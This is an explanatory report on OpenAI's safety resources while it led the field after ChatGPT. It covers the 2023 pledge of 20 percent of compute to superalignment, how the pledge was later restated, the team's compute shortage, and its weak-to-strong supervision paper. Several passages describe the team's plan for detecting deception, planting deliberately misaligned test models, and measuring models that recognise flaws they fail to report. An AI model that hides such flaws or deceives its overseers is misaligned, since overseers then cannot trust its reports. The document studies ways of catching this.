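# OpenAI's safety resources during its lead after ChatGPT

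## How far ahead was OpenAI after ChatGPT, and why might a lead matter for safety?

OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-4, a much more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023, and for about a year no other developer offered the public anything better. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 it had dissolved the team that was to do this research. Former staff, critics and the company have since disagreed about how much OpenAI devoted to safety while it was ahead, and about whether being ahead helped.

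A developer can give four kinds of resources to safety: compute for research and tests, staff, time to test a model before release, and the authority to delay that release if the tests go badly.

### The company and its board

ChatGPT's launch was a small event. In an account reproduced by Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Some of those who did know ran a betting pool on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days, so the chatbot's popularity seems to have largely surprised the company.

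OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and products. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has always controlled this subsidiary. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that investors in the subsidiary could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft, the largest investor, invested $1 billion in 2019 and announced a further multiyear investment in January 2023, which press reports put at about $10 billion.

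The nonprofit's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return, under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

OpenAI restructured again on 28 October 2025, when its for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to advance its stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

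### The market lead

In 2023, OpenAI had both a market lead and a capability lead, which narrowed at different times. A market lead is an advantage over rivals in users and revenue. A capability lead is an advantage in what the best model can do, often stated as the number of months a rival needs to catch up. The main rival in the revenue figures is Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff.

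| Date | ChatGPT's weekly users | OpenAI's annualized revenue | Anthropic's annualized revenue | ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million (November) | $1 billion | – | – |
| January–February 2025 | 400 million | – | $1 billion | 86.6% |
| August–October 2025 | 800 million | $13 billion | – | 71.8% |
| January–February 2026 | over 900 million | about $21 billion | $9 billion | 64.6% |
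| July–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | $50 billion | $65 billion | 56.4% |

OpenAI's own user counts, collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), have risen continuously, but ChatGPT's share of a growing market has fallen. Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, gave ChatGPT 86.6 percent of visits to chatbot sites in January 2025 and 64.6 percent a year later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT's lead shrinks as Gemini surges in AI traffic war*. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports Similarweb data that put ChatGPT at 56.4 percent by September 2026, Google's Gemini at 25.0 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 9.6 percent. ChatGPT's monthly visits still grew from 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September, but Gemini's grew much faster.

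These percentages cover visits through a web browser and leave out phone apps and AI features inside other products, so they measure only part of consumer use. App use shifted in a similar way, at least up to early 2026. Fortune (2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that Gemini's share of the chatbot app market rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent in a year. But Playtech's *ChatGPT își revine spectaculos și atrage peste 81% din traficul chatboturilor AI* reports a count by the firm Graphite that suggests the opposite, with ChatGPT receiving 81.4 percent of visits to six chatbots between July and September 2026 and Gemini only 5 percent. Graphite also started from Similarweb data, but its total for ChatGPT in September, 61 billion visits, is ten times the browser figure, so the two figures must measure different things. On either count, ChatGPT still had more consumer use than any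 rival in late 2026, but it is less certain how much of its early dominance it had lost.

OpenAI fell behind with business customers. In November 2023, Altman announced that over two million developers were building on its models and that more than 92 percent of Fortune 500 companies (the largest American firms by revenue) were among its users, according to Nairametrics' *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users as OpenAI launches GPT-4 Turbo* (2023). The 92 percent figure measures reach rather than market share, since a company could count as a user after a small trial and could also buy from rivals. Revenue better shows how much customers relied on each supplier.

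Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year. By that measure, OpenAI grew from tens of millions of dollars at most before ChatGPT to $1 billion in 2023, then tripled in 2024, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The same paper puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic had $9 billion of that, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in three months and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August.

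Actual quarterly sales show more precisely when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports that OpenAI took in $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, while Anthropic took in $33.24 billion over the same nine months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* puts Anthropic's third-quarter sales at about $17 billion, about 47 percent more than in the second. These figures imply that Anthropic sold roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so OpenAI was still ahead in the first quarter but well behind in the second.

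Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales through partners differently. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the press put OpenAI at $70 billion in September, when its own method gave $50 billion, because the higher figure was an attempt to restate its sales using Anthropic's method. Scaling up OpenAI's second-quarter revenue by the same proportion gives about $9.4 billion, still less than Anthropic's $11.6 billion. The adjustment is crude, and most of OpenAI's numbers reached the press through investors or unnamed sources, but Anthropic seems to have had more revenue that quarter under either method.

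Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* attributes most of Anthropic's gain on OpenAI to coding agents, programs that write and change software with little supervision. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while almost 100 million consumers pay OpenAI for a subscription. Anthropic must therefore have passed OpenAI in business sales earlier than in total revenue, and by a wider margin.

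### The capability lead

OpenAI's technical advantage narrowed much earlier. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has calculated how long each record-setting model kept the highest score. GPT-4 kept it for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models held the record after GPT-4, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

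OpenAI's lead in 2023 was large in score as well as in time. GPT-4 has a score of 125.8, and Claude 2, which Anthropic released that July, has 119.4. By June 2026 the best models were nearly tied. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, while Epoch's own table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Both differences are far smaller than the margin of error. The 2023 gap is also uncertain, because the error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 2 overlap.

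The figure of seven weeks at the top is for a single model, and OpenAI often replaced its own models. When sorted by company, the scores and release dates in Epoch's table suggest that OpenAI held first place almost continuously from September 2024 to June 2026. Google interrupted it twice, for about three weeks each time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI therefore did not lose its capability lead for good in February 2024, but from then on a rival was usually only weeks or a few months behind. By late 2026 OpenAI was no longer clearly in front. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, and Mint's article gives Anthropic a clear lead on tasks that take a model hours or days.

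Epoch worked this out in hindsight, from models that companies had released. In July 2023 nobody at OpenAI could have known that GPT-4 would stay on top for nearly eight more months, or what Google and Anthropic were training. If a lead affects how a company behaves, that's because of what its managers believe about the lead, and OpenAI's managers may have felt much less secure in theirs than its 352-day length would suggest.

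### Two expectations about a leader

A developer that is a year ahead might be expected to use some of that time to be careful. It can hold back a finished model for three more months of tests, or devote a fifth of its chips to safety research, and still be ahead afterwards, while a developer with a two-week lead cannot. On this view, a lead lets a developer be cautious, and safety suffers when rivals close in.

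The opposite expectation is that a leader would speed up, because its customers want the next version, its investors have paid for growth, and its rivals are trying to take its position. Safety work would then get whatever resources were left over. At the end of 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted conventional shares. The cap on their returns was removed the following October. OpenAI presented the money as a means to its mission, and needing money does not prove that a company neglects safety, but the episode shows how much influence investors' wishes had.

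The two expectations depend on different kinds of lead. A capability lead gives a company room for caution, because competitors need time to offer a better model. Pressure to hurry comes mostly from a market lead. OpenAI had both leads from March 2023 to February 2024. After that it kept its customers but had little technical lead, and from the spring of 2026 it also trailed Anthropic in revenue. If a lead allows caution, safety should have had the most resources while OpenAI held both leads, and fewer later. If a lead makes companies hurry, safety should already have been short of resources in 2023, when OpenAI was furthest ahead. A cut in 2025 would do little to distinguish the two accounts, because either can explain it.

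A cautious leader reserves a share of its chips for safety research and doesn't take them back when other teams run short. A hurried one is under pressure to use those chips to serve a hundred million weekly users and train its next model. OpenAI's total supply grew so fast that its safety researchers could have received more chips every year while their share shrank, so both the number of chips and the share matter.

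Safety staff are easier to count than other resources, but changes in their numbers are harder to interpret. A company using its lead cautiously would hire and keep safety researchers and give senior ones a say in decisions, which should be easy for a rich and famous company. A company in a hurry would assign new posts to products and gradually lose its safety staff. But researchers also leave for better offers or over disputes unrelated to safety, so what they say when they leave is stronger evidence than how many leave.

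If a lead makes a company more cautious, testing models for dangerous abilities and failures before release should take longer as they grow more capable, or at least no less time. If a lead makes the company hurry instead, it will set launch dates first and testers will have to work in whatever time is left. The date of any change in testing time matters a great deal, because a company that has just lost its lead also has a reason to cut testing short.

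Authority is the hardest of the four to observe. Someone at a cautious company can stop a release and sometimes does, but at a hurried company managers may overrule or bypass the people who hold that power on paper. OpenAI's rules give the nonprofit considerable formal power. Even Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the 2025 restructuring, concludes that the company's directors must put the mission before shareholders' interests in safety decisions, and that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. But the 2023 board also had formal power over the chief executive, and its decision to fire him lasted less than a week. Whether a launch changed after someone responsible for safety objected to it is therefore better evidence of authority than the rules are.

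## What did OpenAI promise when it pledged 20 percent of its compute?

On 5 July 2023, when GPT-4 was less than four months old and no rival had matched it, OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence. Compute is the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The pledge appeared in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a short post by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. By superintelligence they meant AI much more capable than AGI, which they thought could arrive within the decade. They announced a new Superalignment team, which they would lead together, and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning such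 a system.

People have since interpreted that phrase in several incompatible ways, and the largest interpretation implies many times as much compute as the smallest. The team's plan for using the compute helps narrow down the interpretations.

### The plan for an automated researcher

In 2023, developers aligned chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they rated highly. The method works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike argued that it would fail for systems much smarter than the people judging them, and wrote that OpenAI did not yet have a replacement.

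They proposed to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence. Three weeks later, Leike explained the plan in detail in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He expected the system to take over research one task at a time, from writing the code for an experiment to suggesting what to try next, until it did 99 percent of the work or more. The human team had about 20 people that July, and Leike thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. Copies of the AI would do most of the work, and OpenAI could run more copies by adding chips. Leike called this turning compute into alignment, and said it was the reason OpenAI had made the 20 percent commitment.

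The plan had three steps. The team would first develop a training method for work that people can't judge well unaided. One approach was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes code and another writes a critique of it. A person who would have missed a bug can often recognise it once the critique points it out. The team also wanted to know how far a model trained on easy tasks that people can check would behave as intended on hard tasks that they can't.

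Filan worried that this training could produce critiques that merely sound good to people. Leike agreed that this was one of the main problems to solve, and described a way to measure part of it. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and have another copy write a critique. If the first copy often detects flaws that are missing from the second's critiques, the model can recognise problems that it fails to report.

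The team would then validate the trained system by searching automatically for situations in which it misbehaved and examining its internal workings for signs of deception. The team would not train the system on these checks, so passing them would be independent evidence that it was aligned. Finally, the team would test the procedure by deliberately training some misaligned models and seeing whether its methods caught them. Leike wanted to give these models harmless goals, such as persuading someone to say a particular catchphrase, so that any model the checks missed would do no damage.

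Filan also raised the common objection that a system good enough to do alignment research might already be dangerous, and that if people had managed to align it, they might have few problems left for it to solve. Leike replied that nobody could know in advance which abilities would appear first. He thought a system could be very useful on small, self-contained tasks without pursuing long-term goals of its own, and that it could start by aligning a somewhat better version of itself, which would then continue the work, rather than having to align a superintelligence straight away.

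The four years would end in mid-2027. Leike wanted the team to have the necessary techniques after two years and to mostly finish the automated researcher after three, leaving the last year for superintelligence itself. He said the schedule depended on how fast AI progressed, since GPT-4 had been too weak to help much with the research. OpenAI would count the effort as a success only if the solution came with evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

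### What the 20 percent could mean

Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI then had access to, plus everything in its purchase orders. The pledge therefore counted more than the chips running in July 2023, but it did not count chips that OpenAI ordered later. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at about 20 percent as it bought more, Leike said that it depended on how things went. The team might need much less than its allocation, or it might need a lot more and have to "go back and ask for more".

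According to Leike, OpenAI chose 20 percent because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger figure would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could keep its promise and still train leading models. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* quotes his claim on Twitter that this was the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on it in total. He gave no figures, but a fixed amount could have been that large.

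Many people, even among those who followed AI safety closely, nevertheless took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include future purchases.

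The timing was also unclear, apparently even to the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the figure. According to this person, the team did not know whether it would get 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. This account comes from one anonymous source, but the announcement also gave no schedule, and neither did Leike when he explained the pledge to Filan.

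The pledge is ambiguous partly because compute can mean either a number of machines or the amount of work they do. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips. It could set aside 2,000 of them for all four years. Or it could take a fifth of the work that all 10,000 chips do in one year and spread it over four years, which would keep only 500 chips busy. A company could describe either arrangement as 20 percent of its secured compute over four years, though the first provides four times as much as the second.

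The plan gave some reason to use more of the compute late. Running thousands of copies of an automated researcher would take a lot of processing power, and in 2023 no such researcher existed. Leike said the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use its allocation wisely. But he also wanted the main research questions settled in the first two years, which required experiments on large models. If OpenAI had held back nearly all the compute until the fourth year, it could have met the wording of the pledge but made that schedule impossible.

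The announcement is clearer about who would get the compute. Its opening lines introduce the team and then dedicate the 20 percent to "this effort", which suggests that the compute was for the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the compute to solving superintelligence alignment and calls the team its "chief basic research bet", but expects many other teams to contribute. Leike allowed for both readings when he told Filan that the compute would go to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". So OpenAI presented the team as the main place for the research but did not promise it all of the 20 percent.

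OpenAI did limit what the compute was for. Sutskever and Leike wrote that the team's work was "in addition to" the company's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. On a plain reading, the 20 percent was for aligning superintelligence, whichever team did that work, and OpenAI would have to supply separate compute for ordinary product safety.

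### A fixed amount in a growing company

An example shows how much depends on whether the pledge was a fixed amount. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work over the four years, which makes the pledge 20 units. Suppose also that the company uses 25 units in the first year and triples its use every year after that.

| Year | Company's total use | Pledge spread evenly | Share of that year's use | Pledge mostly in the last year | Share of that year's use | A true 20 percent |
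|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 20% | 1 | 4% | 5 |
| 2 | 75 | 5 | 6.7% | 1 | 1.3% | 15 |
| 3 | 225 | 5 | 2.2% | 1 | 0.4% | 45 |
| 4 | 675 | 5 | 0.7% | 17 | 2.5% | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 20 | 2% | 200 |

If the company spreads the pledged compute evenly over four years, it keeps its promise, but alignment research gets a fifth of the company's compute in the first year and less than a hundredth in the fourth. Twenty percent of each year's use would total 200 units, ten times the pledge. The company could also keep its promise by giving the research nothing for three years and then delivering all 20 units in the fourth, which would take about eleven days' worth of that year's compute.

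The assumed yearly tripling is close to what OpenAI has published. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. The figures end in 2025, so growth up to mid-2027 remains an assumption. They also measure electrical power, and newer chips do more work for the same power, so OpenAI's processing capacity probably grew even faster.

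OpenAI didn't state in its announcement how much compute it had secured, but Friar's figures allow a rough estimate. If it had secured the 0.2 gigawatts of 2023, a fifth would be 0.04 gigawatts, or 6.7 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. The pledge could be considerably larger if it included the purchase orders that Leike mentioned. If those orders already covered all 0.6 gigawatts of 2024, a fifth would be 0.12 gigawatts, or 20 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 6.3 percent in 2025. On either assumption, the fixed pledge could be generous at first, but alignment research's share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the total grew.

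### How OpenAI restated the pledge

By the summer of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, which, according to Kahn's sources, had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. On 22 July five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman questions about safety. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. The senators cited the original announcement in a footnote, but they left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

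Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the pledge had been for at least a fifth of "the computing resources we had secured", to be used for AI safety over "a multi-year period", and that OpenAI was still keeping it. He added that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) shortened this to 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, which again made the promise seem to grow with the company. Altman used similar wording the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced.

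| Version | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured to date | four years | superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | 20% of computing resources | none given | AI safety research |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | at least 20% of the resources OpenAI "had secured" | multi-year | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | at least 20% of "the computing resources" | none given | safety efforts across the company |

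Kwon kept the amount fixed, but readers could tell only from the past tense in "had secured". The words "at least" made the figure a minimum. Altman's version isn't limited to compute already secured. Taken literally, it is a much larger promise, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute for as long as the commitment lasts. But he introduced it with "as we said last july", so he was probably summarising the old pledge loosely rather than making a new one.

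Kwon and Altman both diluted the promise by widening its purpose. The announcement gives some support to their claim that the compute was never meant for one team, since it expected many teams to contribute. It gives much less support to the idea that any safety work would count, since OpenAI had described the safety of current products as separate work already under way. If that work counts towards the 20 percent, the company can meet part of its pledge with work it would have done anyway. In the example above, a company that already used 15 units on product safety would need only 5 more to reach 20, instead of the full 20 for superintelligence. Replacing four years with "a multi-year period" also removed the deadline for judging the result.

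OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an accounting of the pledge. Kwon told the senators that the company was upholding it, but didn't give the steps they had asked for or say how much compute it had delivered. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), an August 2026 post on OpenAI's compute strategy, mentions investment in safety but doesn't give its share. The 20 percent in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* refers to the compute needed for a monitoring programme OpenAI introduced in 2026, not to the pledge. To check the original pledge, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, how much of it the company has since used for alignment, and which projects it counts. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver the full amount on time.

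## How much compute did the Superalignment team get, and what did it produce?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute the Superalignment team received. The main public account is Kahn's Fortune article from May 2024, published days after OpenAI dissolved the team. His sources agreed that the team never had close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

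OpenAI allocated its compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for flex compute, or extra time on the company's AI chips, for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had no reserve of its own and got its compute through this budget, so OpenAI's four-year promise to the team depended on decisions managers made each quarter.

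About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests, even though its regular budget was already far below 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, informed the team of the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. One source said that the team did some research but lacked the compute to pursue its more ambitious ideas.

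These people all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. People who lose an argument over resources may exaggerate how unfair it was. But about six of them agreed on the main point, and Leike had said publicly that his team sometimes struggled for compute, so the shortage itself seems well established.

Kahn's sources gave no figure for the team's share, so "nothing close to 20 percent" could mean 2 percent or 10. If OpenAI had meant to deliver a quarter of the pledge each year, the team could have been on schedule with only 5 percent in its first year. The sources' account shows that the team didn't have the full 20 percent to work with, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had already broken a promise that ran until 2027. It also doesn't contradict Kwon's claim that July that OpenAI was keeping the pledge, because he counted safety work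 across the whole company.

The refusals are harder to reconcile with the pledge. The team had experiments it wanted to run and was asking for more compute, but managers turned it down. OpenAI could reasonably have saved the compute for later if the team had had no use for it yet. Managers don't seem to have treated the pledge as entitling the team to compute.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have brought out better evidence, but the trial doesn't appear to have produced a public figure or document on the team's compute. Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its promise to remain a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified over three weeks, and the evidence included Brockman's private journal and the men's text messages, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's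 Altman over Elon Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as being over whether either Altman or Musk could be trusted to value safety above money and control. But ABC News reported that the judge had warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, and the legal question was about OpenAI's structure. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

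### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the staff forced his return. Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, was on that board. He voted to fire Altman, told him the news, and said a few days later that he deeply regretted it. He then lost his board seat and never returned to work, though he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources denied some press reports that he led the team remotely during those months, and said he no longer had access to its work. They thought he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

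Another source disputed this history and said that the shortage had troubled the team from the start. The other five said it got worse in November, which implies that it already existed, so the sources disagree only about how bad the first four months were. The five-to-one split is a weak reason to prefer the majority's account, since the sources may have joined at different times or seen different parts of the budget. Only the quarterly budgets for 2023 could settle the question, and OpenAI hasn't published them.

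The date matters because OpenAI's position was so strong from July to November 2023. No rival had a model as good as GPT-4, ChatGPT dominated its market, the pledge was new, and Sutskever was still a director. If the team was already badly short of chips in those months, then a long lead, a public promise and a powerful sponsor together weren't enough to get it what it needed. That would be strong evidence against the idea that a lead makes a developer cautious.

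If the serious trouble began only after November, OpenAI's internal politics explain more of it. GPT-4 remained the leading model until the end of February 2024, so the company still had its lead when the team's access to compute got worse. But the team had lost its advocate, who had just tried to remove the chief executive.

In both versions, the trouble began before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, so neither supports a third explanation, that OpenAI took compute away from safety because rivals had caught up. OpenAI's managers may still have feared competitors who hadn't yet caught up.

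### What else OpenAI used its chips for

OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests that the Superalignment team competed for chips mainly with other researchers, rather than with ChatGPT, which had 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

Epoch AI reconstructed that spending from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

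Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only about $500 million of that $5 billion paid for the training runs that produced released models, including GPT-4.5. OpenAI spent the rest on experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and basic research.

| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
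| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Total | $6.8 billion | |

Any compute the Superalignment team received would fall under experiments and other R&D, by far the largest category in Epoch's estimate, which doesn't separate safety research from the rest. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final training runs took 23 and 12 percent of R&D compute spending. Epoch's estimate also fits Kahn's report that the head of research, rather than someone in charge of ChatGPT, told the team its requests had been turned down.

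These figures have several weaknesses. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They presumably leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. They also cover 2024, when the team existed for less than five months, and the division may have been different in 2023.

Yearly totals also hide short periods of intense demand. Epoch estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months, probably starting in May 2024. A manager preparing for a run like that might refuse a small request even while the company's total compute was growing quickly.

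The same figures allow a rough estimate of the pledge's cost. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing capacity was about 6.7 percent of its 2024 capacity, according to the company's own power figures. If cost rose in line with power, reserving that much for alignment throughout 2024 would have cost about $450 million, nearly as much as the final training runs of every model released. On the narrower reading, OpenAI owed a fifth of one year's compute and could spread it over four years, so the 2024 cost would have been about $110 million, or 2 percent of R&D compute. OpenAI could easily have afforded the smaller sum, but the larger one would have forced it to give up a noticeable amount of other research.

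OpenAI's compute supply has since grown greatly. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and says that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on all compute in 2026. Even the larger version of the pledge would now be a small part of the company's budget.

### A weak model supervises a strong one

The team published its first paper in December 2023, five months after OpenAI announced the pledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model smarter than its human supervisors will copy the mistakes in their judgments or can learn what they meant, a question central to the team's plan.

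No superhuman model existed to test this on, so the researchers used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They hoped the large model had already learned what the task required from its earlier training on huge amounts of text, so the supervisor would only have to get it to use that knowledge.

In each experiment, the researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, on which it made some mistakes. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

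They compared the three scores with a measure called the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right and the large model gets 80 percent when it learns from correct answers. If the large model gets 70 percent after learning from the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half the gap, a result of 0.5. A result of zero means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a result of one means it did as well as it does when it learns from correct answers.

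The team tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The first kind of task was answering 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense. The second was choosing the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using data from ChatGPT's training.

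| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best improvement the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | higher, especially for large students |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | about 10%, almost never over 20% | roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more |

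The students almost always did better than their supervisors, which wasn't obvious in advance because training had rewarded them for copying. The large improvement on language questions came from changing the training objective. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever its answer differs from the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. With this term, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on these questions, although its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

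The same method didn't work for every task. For chess, the team used a chain of models in which the smallest supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next. The chain helped little with language questions and not at all with predicting human preferences.

The preference task, which matters most for alignment, had the worst results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a model that predicts people's preferences. If a large model recovers only a tenth of the gap on this task, the method that aligned ChatGPT will probably work poorly on models much smarter than people, as the researchers themselves concluded.

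They also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing to predict what a person would say, so they may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a smaller model's. Second, GPT-4 had probably seen human answers to similar questions during its training. A superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to draw on, so its knowledge could be harder to bring out. The team called its methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in practice.

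The paper was an advance because it let researchers measure progress with few resources on a problem they had mostly discussed in theory. But it covered only one part of the first of the three steps in the team's plan.

### Grants to outside researchers

The team also paid for research outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for work on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, but doesn't give each partner's contribution. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and research expenses. More than $2 million that the team had planned to award as prizes went into the programme instead, according to a note on a talk by Burns (2023), also titled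 *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

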